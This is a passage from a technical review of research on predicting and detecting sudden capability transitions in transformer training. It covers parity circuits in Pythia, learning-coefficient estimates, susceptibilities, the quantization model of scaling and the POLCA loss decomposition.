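The cleanest test uses parity, a task in which the network sees a string of 0s and 1s and has to say whether a particular set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Someone who knows all but one of those bits can still only guess, so a partly built circuit does no better than chance. Dong first trained small transformers on parities of fewer bits, then gave them larger ones. When three bits were left to learn, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-bit parity, 6,225 for a four-bit one and 5,412 for a five-bit one.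 The wait seemed to depend on how many bits were left to learn and hardly at all on the size of the finished circuit, although the uncertainty on each median was wide.

An earlier task, adding up K preceding numbers, failed as a test because the networks found a shortcut that needed only two earlier positions when K was 3 or more. Learning to add six numbers took 962 steps, while the rate law predicted roughly 300,000. Dong withdrew the estimate of β from that task. This also limits the theory, because researchers can't usefully predict timing from the rate law until they know which solution the network will find.

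Dong tested whether circuits in Pythia models need all their parts to work by removing parts one at a time. Across 32 combinations of ability, model size and checkpoint, removing one necessary part left a median of 17% of the ability. If each part had contributed a proportional share, 50–83% would have remained. Removing a random head left all of it. This shows that the working circuit needs all its parts, but it doesn't show that training failed to reward the parts while they were forming. In the product model of Singh and colleagues, setting any part to zero also destroys the ability, yet each part improves steadily because the others already help a little.

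Dong also varied the share of repeated passages in the training data. When they made up 26% or less of the mix, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model did not form the circuit for copying them in any of 12 runs. At 28%, it formed the circuit in four of five runs. Larger batches did not make up for too small a share. After 3,600 steps on ordinary text, the model could no longer learn to copy from a mix that had worked earlier, although its validation loss had been falling smoothly. The heads had apparently settled into other attention patterns, since resetting the query and key weights restored the ability to learn in six of six runs, while resetting the value and output weights restored it in none.

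The theory assumes that, before the circuit forms, random variation in training shuffles the weights until their earlier values no longer affect what happens next. Dong states this assumption, called mixing, explicitly, but nobody has proved it for transformers trained by SGD. The physicists' formulas for crossing a barrier apply only if it holds. Mixing implies that waiting times are memoryless, so a network that has trained for 5,000 steps without forming the circuit should need as many more steps, on average, as one that has just begun. In the summing task, waiting times came close to this pattern at the hardest settings, while at the easiest ones all runs formed the circuit at nearly the same step. Dong treats this result as a test that the assumption could have failed, not as a proof. For parity, theorems about how hard it is to learn support the exponential term without assuming mixing.

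The barrier also looks much lower in language models. Each extra part multiplied the wait at least elevenfold in the parity task, but only about 1.25-fold in Pythia. Dong suggests that real circuits form in stages, with the easy parts first, which leaves only a small step where parts must form together. This is plausible, but a barrier this low means that parts having to coincide by chance explains little of the delay. Mutual reinforcement between growing parts could also explain the delay.

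### Transformers that can be solved

Some recent models are simple enough to analyze exactly but still resemble parts of real transformers. Lavie and colleagues reduced a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token to two numbers, the strength of uniform attention and the strength of the copying pattern. They used these to calculate how much data the layer needs. With standard attention, this threshold grows roughly as L·(ln L)², where L is the sequence length. They then trained networks with many combinations of sequence length, vocabulary and data size, and the loss dropped at the predicted threshold.

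Two results connect the Bayesian theory to gradient descent. The theory matched networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, as well as networks trained with an algorithm that samples from the posterior. Lavie and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, the most probable solution is one that gradient descent with weight decay would move towards. But each point in the comparison comes from the end of a separate run, so the match is still little evidence about timing within one run. With linear attention, Adam sometimes settled on a worse solution, and the comparison leaves out those runs.

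Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, exactly solve the equations of motion that describe how the weights of one linear attention head change during training. They separately calculate a free energy, which predicts the errors the network reaches after long training.

Theory can also predict the loss at which a model plateaus without predicting how long the plateau lasts. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style transformers to complete sentences from an invented grammar, in which hidden symbols branch into groups of two or three over several levels. Parley calculated the loss of an ideal predictor that uses only the last few tokens, then of predictors that also use successively deeper hidden symbols. The transformers' loss curves flattened near these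 values. At each plateau, simple classifiers could read the corresponding hidden symbols from the network's activations. How much data each stage needs remains an open question. These values could therefore be used to identify which stage a model had reached and how much its loss would fall at the next one, but not when that fall would happen, and nobody can calculate them for natural language.

### What could be seen beforehand

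The accounts point an observer to different places:

| Account | What changes before the jump | What the observer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle-to-saddle | The weights of the next mode or head grow from a tiny size | Which direction in the weights to measure |
| Singular learning theory | Influence and other fluctuations rise while two solutions are about equally probable | Which examples to compare |
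| Conjunction | Parts that are useful alone appear early, but the final joint step gives no sign | Which parts the circuit needs |

In the free-energy example, both solutions have at least 1% of the probability during about 1,000 of 42,600 examples, so the warning would be brief. Because the transition in standard attention is first-order, Lavie and colleagues conclude that the start of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". They expect a warning only with linear attention.

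Dong disputes this, citing the timing of induction heads. In five Pythia models, the induction score took about 1.24 times as many training steps to reach its halfway mark as the previous-token score took to reach its own. Dong then used that same ratio to predict the timing in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was 1.244 in OLMo 1B, which is from a different model family. By this rule, if a previous-token head forms at step 1,000, an induction head should form at about step 1,240.

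The two results are compatible because they concern different steps. Lavie and colleagues study how the previous-token head forms as the amount of data varies, while Dong measures from the point when that head exists. Even if the previous-token head forms without warning, its appearance could still help predict when the induction head that depends on it will form. Dong's test is also stronger than most retrospective ones, since the ratio was fixed before the other models were measured. But five of those six models were versions of Pythia trained on a deduplicated copy of the same data, and all the training runs had finished long before the test.

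The ratio's regularity fits poorly with the conjunction account. That account implies a memoryless wait, which has a standard deviation as large as its average, so the interval between the two heads should vary widely from model to model. The steady interval fits better with one part growing at a predictable rate once another is in place, as in saddle-to-saddle learning.

Of the quantities in these theories, the learning coefficient is best suited to a search for circuits that nobody has described. Researchers can estimate it at any checkpoint by disturbing the weights and measuring only how the loss changes. To use Dong's clock or the growth of a mode, they must already know at least part of the coming circuit.

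## Finding stages of training from the shape of the loss landscape

A change in the trend of the learning coefficient λ during training may reveal an internal transition that no test covers. Most of this work comes from Timaeus and its collaborators. They first computed one number for a whole network and later narrowed the measurement to single attention heads, kinds of data and individual tokens.

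### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

With millions of weights, nobody can measure the volume of low-loss settings directly. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead disturb the weights around a checkpoint w* and measure how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*).

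The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. A chain of samples starts at w* and repeatedly moves from w to

w − (ε/2)·[nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise.

The gradient ∇ℓ moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise scatters them. If moving the weights in many directions leaves the loss unchanged, the samples spread out along those directions and the loss rises little.

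A single weight with loss w² shows why the average needs rescaling. Without the tether, the samples follow a bell curve whose average loss is 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. Both results are the exact values of λ. In a steeper valley, 100w², the samples spread only a tenth as far, and the estimate is again 1/2. The coefficient therefore doesn't measure curvature, which is a hundred times larger in the steeper valley.

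The user has to choose several settings, and bad choices can ruin the estimate:

| Setting | What it controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | How far each step moves | Too small, and the estimate never settles; too large, and it explodes |
| Scale nβ | How strongly the loss confines the samples | Too high, and the gradient drowns out the noise |
| Tether γ | How close the samples stay to the checkpoint | Too weak, and the chain escapes to a better solution |
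| Chains and steps | How many samples enter the average | Too few, and the estimate is noisy |

Hoogland and colleagues tuned these settings on finished models and then checked them on earlier checkpoints, where settings that work at the end of training can fail. For their language model they used 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, a total of 4,000 steps, or 8% of the 50,000 in the training run. Estimating λ at all the checkpoints took around 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 for training. In further runs they used fewer chains, and estimation took about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 for training.

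### Five stages in a small language model

In the Bayesian theory, the posterior stays concentrated around one solution before it shifts to another, so λ should level off between transitions. Hoogland and colleagues therefore treat plateaus in the curve of estimated λ as the boundaries between stages. They smooth the curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of training time, and mark a boundary wherever the slope is at or near zero.

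Their language model had two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs and 3.4 million weights. The table combines the stages with the changes in loss and λ reported in an earlier version of the work, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
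| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It starts to use word order and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

A program can find the boundaries without further judgement once someone has chosen the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance for a slope near zero. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. In three runs, the program divided the last stage further, but the estimates were noisy by then and Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from the extra boundaries.

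λ can show that something changed, but the researchers had to know what to look for to work out what happened in each stage. Hoogland and colleagues chose this architecture because Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads in it, and then measured common token sequences, attention to the previous token and the induction pattern.

The stages also match the circuits less closely than the table suggests. The stages cover the whole run, so any change must fall inside one of them, and a match is most informative when the change begins or ends near a boundary. The first boundary fits well, since the model's predictions were closest to simple pair statistics at about step 900. The induction circuit fits less well, because its heads began to connect during the second stage, before attention patterns or outputs showed the circuit, and attention to the previous token rose through both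 the third and fourth stages.

A one-layer model partly supports the method. It too came closest to pair statistics at step 900, where the method also placed a boundary. But the method found an earlier boundary around step 400, followed by a fall in λ that Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate closely.

The 2024 version also tried a second detector, which projects the path of the model's outputs on fixed inputs through training onto a few main directions and looks for sharp turns. The turns came near steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to two of the boundaries. This agreement mildly supports those boundaries, because the two methods measure different things. But the same kind of projection can produce regular curves even from a random walk, so a turn alone is weak evidence of a transition.

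This analysis took place after training had finished, and the method would be harder to run during training. The smoothing at each point uses later checkpoints, and a plateau is hard to recognise until the curve has left it. An observer would therefore detect a boundary between stages some time after the model had crossed it.

### When a network becomes simpler

The second model in the study, which had about 52,000 weights, performed linear regression. It received up to eight examples of a hidden linear rule, each pairing four input numbers with a noisy output, and then had to predict the output for a new input. The rule changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

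In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to ignore the examples and predict roughly zero, which is the best guess without them. Between 1,000 and 40,000 steps, it learned to use the examples, and λ rose. From 40,000 to 320,000 steps, λ fell, although predictions on typical inputs kept improving. The model got worse on unusually large inputs, and many of the weights that rescale its internal activations shrank to nearly zero. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the remaining 180,000 steps. All five stages appeared in each of five runs.

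The shrinking weights plausibly explain the fall in λ. When a scaling weight reaches zero, some of the weights that depend on it can change without affecting the output, and this freedom lowers λ. Training included no penalty on the size of the weights, so the simplification came from the training process itself. Hoogland and colleagues did not show that the shrinkage accounts for the whole fall.

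Falling complexity is hard to explain with the theories behind the method. Saddle-to-saddle learning and the usual example in singular learning theory both lead to more complex solutions. The free-energy formula favours the simpler of two solutions with the same loss, but it does not explain why training passed through the more complex one first, because an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on it.

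Two of this model's four boundaries were clearly visible in the loss. Statistics based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, revealed only one. λ takes more compute than these standard measurements, but it picked out changes that both missed.

### One head or one kind of data

A single number for a whole network cannot show where a change happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) restricted the estimate to one head by disturbing only that head's weights, and to one kind of data, such as computer code, by measuring the loss on that data. They applied both restrictions to the same two-layer language model.

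Each head then has its own curve through training. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by similarity, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had determined separately using attention patterns and ablations. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, ended with low values, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones.

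Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye because eight curves per layer are too few for the usual statistical criteria. The groups fitted to one run largely carried over to three others, with a few heads misplaced. At the end of training, ablating heads by swapping in activations from another text ranked them in nearly the same order as the refined coefficient did. Ablation generally takes less compute, so the refined coefficient's main advantage is the shapes of its curves.

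Code repeats variable names and syntax, so induction heads should matter more there, and heads that store ordinary phrases should matter less. The measurements on code supported both predictions. The two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. When Wang and colleagues ablated that head, the model's worst-affected predictions tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

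The most interesting result concerns multigrams, which are common token sequences that can contain gaps. A single attention head can learn simple multigrams, but nested brackets may require heads in both layers working together. Wang and colleagues expected heads to start working together across layers around the third stage, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. They therefore used the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer as their data, so that the coefficient would reflect only simple multigrams.

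On this data, the values for a group of first-layer heads fell relative to those on ordinary text. This was surprising because ablations indicated that these heads handled multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads were shifting from simple sequences to passing information to the second layer. They tested this by disrupting only the information that a second-layer bracket-matching head received from the first-layer multigram heads. With nested brackets, the disruption began to raise the loss at about the point in training they had predicted. With simple brackets, it had little effect by the end of training. The connections between the two groups of heads also strengthened together.

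This is the strongest example in this line of work of finding a circuit that nobody had described. The refined coefficient pointed to particular heads, and a separate intervention confirmed part of the explanation. The search was still guided, because Wang and colleagues already suspected that the layers would work together and designed the data to reveal this.

Their extra runs also cast doubt on using a fall in λ as a warning. In the main run, λ fell just before the induction heads formed, and in the one-layer model a similar fall preceded a bump in the loss. But Wang and colleagues found no such fall in some runs of the two-layer model, although Hoogland and colleagues reported one in all five of theirs. The two studies used different sampler settings, which may explain the disagreement.

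### How heads respond to a shift in the data

Someone using refined coefficients has to choose the data that might expose a change. A susceptibility instead measures how a part of the network would respond if one kind of data became slightly more common. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define it for a head C and a token y that follows the text x as

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

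Here L is the average loss, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only the head's weights move. The covariance is taken over the same kind of noisy samples as before. In effect, the formula gives the rate at which the head's refined coefficient would change if the token became more common in that context. Baker and colleagues prove that the covariance gives this rate, so they do not need to alter the data or retrain the model.

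Suppose one disturbance of a head raises the average loss by 0.01 and another raises it by 0.03. If the second also harms the prediction of "cat" more than it harms the average prediction, the covariance is positive and χ is negative, which means the head is helping to predict "cat". If χ is positive, damaging the head tends to make "cat" more likely, so the head normally suppresses it.

Baker and colleagues computed these values for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model, on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the heads' responses vary together. The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It reflected word boundaries and was nearly the same for every head. The second component was positive for every head in the induction circuit and negative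 for all the others. This held in four runs with different seeds.

That is strong evidence that the responses contain the circuit, because the analysis had no information about the heads' functions. But the second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers could compare it with a circuit they already knew, but someone searching for an unknown circuit would need another reason to take such a small component seriously.

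### Watching the responses develop

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used the same measurements to visualize the model's development. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They mapped the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 using UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together.

The map is long and thin, with tokens that most heads promote at one end and tokens that most heads suppress at the other. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 it became thicker, as tokens in induction patterns separated from the rest. The underlying susceptibilities for these tokens began to change slowly around step 2,000 and sped up shortly before step 10,000. The usual induction scores changed mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000. In hindsight, the slow early change in susceptibilities could have given some warning, though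 the connections between heads also began to strengthen at about step 2,000.

The map contained an unexpected group of whitespace tokens, which had split off from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as what Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". The tokens in the fin follow other spaces, and those further out tend to follow longer runs of spaces, so the model seems to distinguish spaces by how many came before them. The researchers found a similar overall map in four runs, but could not fully explain how the model makes this distinction.

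The fin comes closer to unguided discovery than the multigram circuit does, because nobody was looking for a mechanism that counts spaces. But the researchers had coloured the map by token types chosen in advance, and whitespace was one of them. Their tokenizer also produces unusually many separate spaces, which probably made the fin more prominent. UMAP can distort distances, so they checked the pattern against the original susceptibilities. So far they have found a regularity in how the heads respond, and linking it to a circuit would require interventions like those on the bracket-matching head.

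*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the approach to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. It uses 780,000 susceptibility vectors and reports responses to hundreds of patterns, including sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax, compared with the eight token types used for the smaller model. It also reports that the structure persists across model sizes. Researchers would have to follow the clusters through saved checkpoints to find out when each one appeared.

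### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the gap between the average reward an agent earns and the most it could earn. They prove that a version of the free-energy formula still holds under their assumptions, so agents should move from simple strategies to complex ones with lower regret as they gain experience.

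An agent's experience depends on its own behaviour, so an agent that always turns left learns little about what lies to the right. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to past episodes that the strategy under evaluation would have made more likely.

They tested the theory on an agent that moves around a grid in search of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose.

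The result matches the predicted trade-off and extends the method to a different kind of training. It contributes less to detecting changes, because the falls in regret already revealed them. λ might be more useful when an agent is tested too narrowly. A test that always puts the cheese in the top-left corner would do little to distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that heads for the corner. Elliott and colleagues' experiment did not test whether λ could reveal this difference before regret did.

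### Errors on a slope

λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, but all these estimates are made during training, when the network usually has not reached one. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough tether kept the estimates stable. They left open why the method works away from a minimum, and stable estimates can still measure the wrong thing.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the error for a loss that is a straight slope with gradient g. The samples slide downhill, so their average loss is lower than the loss at the checkpoint, and the estimate becomes

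−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

This is negative, although a true learning coefficient cannot be. With the settings Wang and colleagues used in their work on refined coefficients (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), the error is −4.5‖g‖². A gradient of size 0.6 would lower the estimate by about 1.6, as much as the entire dip in the language model's third stage. Real losses also curve, so this is only a rough guide, but a small dip could come from a change in slope.

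Cai starts from an alternative estimate that uses the variance of the sampled losses:

λ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of the loss.

For a loss of w², this again gives 1/2. It doesn't use the loss at the checkpoint as a baseline, so errors in that baseline can't affect it. But training programs measure the loss on small batches, and the differences between batches add to the variance. To correct for this, Cai measures the loss several times at the same weights, on fresh batches, and subtracts the variation between those measurements.

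The correction made a large difference in five small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. Forty epochs into training, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The uncorrected estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, whereas the corrected estimate fell until the middle of training and then rose in 19 of 20 combinations of run and tether strength.

Cai's method does not solve the problem of slopes. On a straight slope, the variance estimate is wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, so both estimates still depend on the tether. Because the errors have opposite signs, comparing the two estimates could show whether a bend in the curve comes from the slope. The boundaries in the transformer studies would be more convincing if this comparison showed that they did not.

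### Cost and the lack of a live test

The most detailed results come from a model with about 3 million weights. In larger models, each sampling step takes more computation, and susceptibilities require more sets of samples because each part of the network needs its own. The small model has 16 heads, while a model with 40 layers of 40 heads would need 1,600 sets at each checkpoint. Baker and colleagues regard the need for separate samples as the main obstacle to scaling, although they expect the sampling method itself to work in larger models.

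*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* suggests a way to avoid part of this computation. It measures influence as the covariance between the losses on two examples, so one set of samples can be used for every pair of examples, without a separate set for each head. Because influence should peak during a transition, the paper proposes using it to find transitions in training. In its language-model experiments, sudden changes in influence coincided with stages that researchers had already identified.

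None of these studies tested its signal while training was in progress. The researchers did make predictions about particular heads or kinds of data, but they checked them on finished runs. For a live test, they would have to fix the sampler settings and the rule for raising an alarm in advance, then count both the false alarms and the transitions detected.

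## Finding hidden transitions in the losses of single examples

Most measurements of the loss landscape start from a loss averaged over many examples, which can hide the sudden changes researchers are looking for. Suppose a model learns 100 skills over 100,000 training steps, one in each window of 1,000 steps, and each skill lowers the average loss by 0.01. The average loss then falls from 3 to 2 along a nearly straight line. Even if the model learns each skill in just 100 of the 1,000 steps, the ordinary variation between batches would hide the individual drops of 0.01.

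If each skill affects its own 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens falls by 1 within the window, so the model suddenly gives the right token about 2.7 times as much probability. But the average loss would follow the same straight line if the loss on every token fell by 0.01 in every window. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at smaller groups of examples, and if nobody has named the skill, they don't know which examples belong together.

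Changes in opposite directions on different examples can also cancel, so the average loss shows little of either. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute an abrupt early slowdown in language models' improvement to "zero-sum learning", in which improving on some examples makes the model worse on others.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

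Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this picture into a theory. They wanted to explain why the average loss falls so predictably as models and datasets grow, even though particular abilities appear suddenly. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the share of tokens that the k-th skill helps to predict follows a power law:

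p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1).

If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, the removable loss left after n skills is proportional to the sum of p(k) over all later skills, which falls roughly as n^(−α). With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many skills reduces the removable loss to about 40% of its previous value.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity tasks at once. Part of the input specified the task, which was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. Task frequencies followed the power law, so some tasks were much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for more common tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. In a similar experiment with 64 tasks, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) found that the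 drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical task.

Minniti and colleagues also built tasks that need two skills. The answer was 0 if two parities were both 1, and otherwise 1. One parity was private to the task and the other was shared between tasks. A network that has learned neither parity can reach a loss of about 0.81 bits at best, by always giving the answer 1 a probability of 75%. If it has learned only the private parity, it can give the right answer a probability of 100% half the time and 50% otherwise, for an average loss of 0.5 bits. In the run they highlight, the loss on one task fell to about this level, levelled off, and fell again when the network learned the shared parity. The loss curve for a token that needs several skills can therefore have several steps, and with enough steps the curve will look smooth.

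These experiments show that many jumps can add up to a smooth curve. They are weaker evidence that language models learn this way, because in parity tasks, like those in Dong's experiments, only a complete circuit improves performance. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it dropped at several sizes. They call the first kind of token monogenic (depending on one skill) and the second polygenic (depending on several), terms borrowed from genetics.

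They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps behind each token. The sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run per model size. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes a more gradual process, in which models first learn short word sequences and then slowly refine their predictions of rarer ones. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps.

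If the theory is right, how often a skill appears in the training data should help to predict when a model will learn it. In the 64-task experiment, the network learned more frequent tasks earlier (with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time), but all the tasks were equally hard. Minniti and colleagues argue that the waiting time is proportional to a skill's difficulty divided by its frequency, and that the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. In another experiment, they varied how often the network saw composed tasks relative to the simpler tasks they build on. The network learned the simpler tasks first at a ratio of 1.1, but at a ratio of 5 it learned most of the composed tasks first, apparently by a direct route. Frequency alone therefore cannot predict the order, and researchers have to identify a skill before they can count how often it is useful.

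### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for skills that nobody had named by grouping tokens according to which weights affect their predictions. They computed the gradient of the loss on each token, which measures how a small change to each weight would change that loss. Two tokens that depend on the same circuit should have gradients that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore rescaled all gradients to the same length, measured the angle between every pair, and used a standard clustering method to group tokens whose gradients were separated by small angles.

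They applied this to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model (19 million weights, not counting embeddings) already predicted with a loss below 0.1. With 400 clusters, many groups had a recognisable theme. In one, the tokens were different numbers, but each continued a numbered sequence. Most groups contained a single repeated token, but it was usually predictable for the same reason each time.

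The theory predicts that the sizes of these groups also follow a power law, with an exponent of about −1.08 given how loss falls as the Pythia models get larger. The measured exponent was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the theory but also with quite different values.

The method has two limitations for detecting transitions. It uses a single finished model and only tokens that the model predicts well, so it can suggest what the model has learned but not when. It also puts each token in exactly one group, although Michaud and colleagues had found that most tokens seem to depend on several skills.

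### Dividing one token's loss among directions

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to solve the second problem by splitting each token's loss curve into several curves. Their method is called POLCA, for Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It assumes that learning a skill moves the weights along a particular direction. The part of the loss change that comes from this direction should then drop at the same moment for every token that needs the skill, whatever else is happening to those tokens. The method has five steps:

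1. Choose the directions. At each of a series of checkpoints, the researchers find the direction in which the average loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions they already have. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian.
2. For each token and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, work out how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction.
3. Add up these contributions over training. This gives one curve per token and direction, the projected loss.
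4. For each direction separately, cluster the tokens whose curves have similar shapes. A token can belong to one cluster along one direction and to a different one along another.
5. Date the break in each curve.

The first-order formula for the second step is

change in loss of token x along b ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩.

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along direction b at checkpoint t, and the second is the distance that the weights moved along b before the next checkpoint. This treats the loss as a straight slope, which is risky here because the directions were chosen for their curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore add a second-order term,

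½ · λ(x, b) · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩²,

where λ(x, b) is the curvature of the token's loss along b. Computing it exactly for every token would be too expensive. They take the curvature of the average loss and scale it by how much the token's slope along b changed, compared with the change in the average slope.

Suppose the weights move 0.1 along direction b₁ in each of the first two intervals between checkpoints, then 0.1 along b₂ in each of the next two. The token's loss has a slope of −5 along whichever direction the weights are moving and 0 along the other. To first order, every interval lowers the loss by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. (If the curvature along b₁ were 10, the second-order term would add ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, and the fall would be 0.45.) Leaving curvature aside, the curves are:

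| Checkpoint | Projected loss along b₁ | Projected loss along b₂ | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The total is a straight line, but the curve for b₁ stops falling at checkpoint 2 and the curve for b₂ starts falling there.

Kangaslahti and colleagues locate a break in time with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for sudden rises in grammar scores. It finds the sharpest upward bend in any curve, even a smooth one. A rising score bends upwards when it takes off, but a falling loss bends upwards when it levels off. Applied as written, the formula therefore marks the end of the fall along b₁. Finding the start of the fall along b₂ requires looking for the sharpest downward bend instead.

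### Carrying in three-digit addition

The first experiment used a task whose skills the researchers knew. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights for 10,000 steps to add pairs of three-digit numbers and write a four-digit answer, such as 348 + 275 = 0623. Each digit position is one skill, and carrying is another. In this example, the tens column adds 4, 7 and the 1 carried from the units. The researchers followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums, measured them at least every 20 steps, and added a new direction every 200 steps, for 50 in total.

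They discarded directions along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run, because training often just bounces back and forth along the steepest directions. For each remaining direction, they also dropped the digits whose own loss had risen along it, an average of 2,361 out of 5,000. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, excluded more digits that did not fit any group.

When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the ordinary loss curves, they got two groups that largely separated the digit positions but not the carries. With POLCA, one of the two leading directions corresponded to the thousands digit and the other to carrying. The table gives the highest share of carries in any cluster, and the share of clusters whose average break came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened. The researchers call these late breaks hidden breakthroughs.

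| How the loss was divided | Purest cluster of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 51.4% | 0% |
| By single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| By random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| By Hessian directions, from checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| By Hessian directions (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

In random sums, nearly half of all tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so a 51.4% share of carries shows almost no sorting. POLCA's purest cluster is a real improvement, and it contained about 74% of the carries that the clustering had not set aside. Without the second-order term, the purest cluster was still 94.8% carries, so the term contributed little.

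The comparison gives POLCA two advantages. The undivided loss produced two clusters, while POLCA produced several for each of dozens of directions and was judged by the best of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering settings on this task and chose Hessian directions because those did best on it. However, dividing the loss along 50 single weights also allowed many attempts and did clearly worse, so the number of attempts can't fully explain POLCA's better result.

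### Grammatical patterns in Wikipedia text

For the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They followed 12,600 tokens every 200 steps, using 30 directions. Four of the directions failed the test of lowering the average loss.

Here nobody had a list of the right skills, so the researchers needed a way to label the clusters. A program tagged each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. A cluster had a simple label if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of its tokens at one of these four positions. The researchers then read the most frequent tokens and the ten most typical contexts, and wrote a more specific description by hand.

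Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained commas that close a parenthetical phrase. Another contained noun phrases in apposition, like "the capital" in "Lima, the capital". A third contained noun phrases that follow a comma but are not in apposition, such as items in a list. The projected losses of these last two clusters moved in opposite directions. Clusters of the ordinary loss curves showed breaks only very early in training, and the only linguistic pattern among them was the continuation of a noun that the tokenizer had split.

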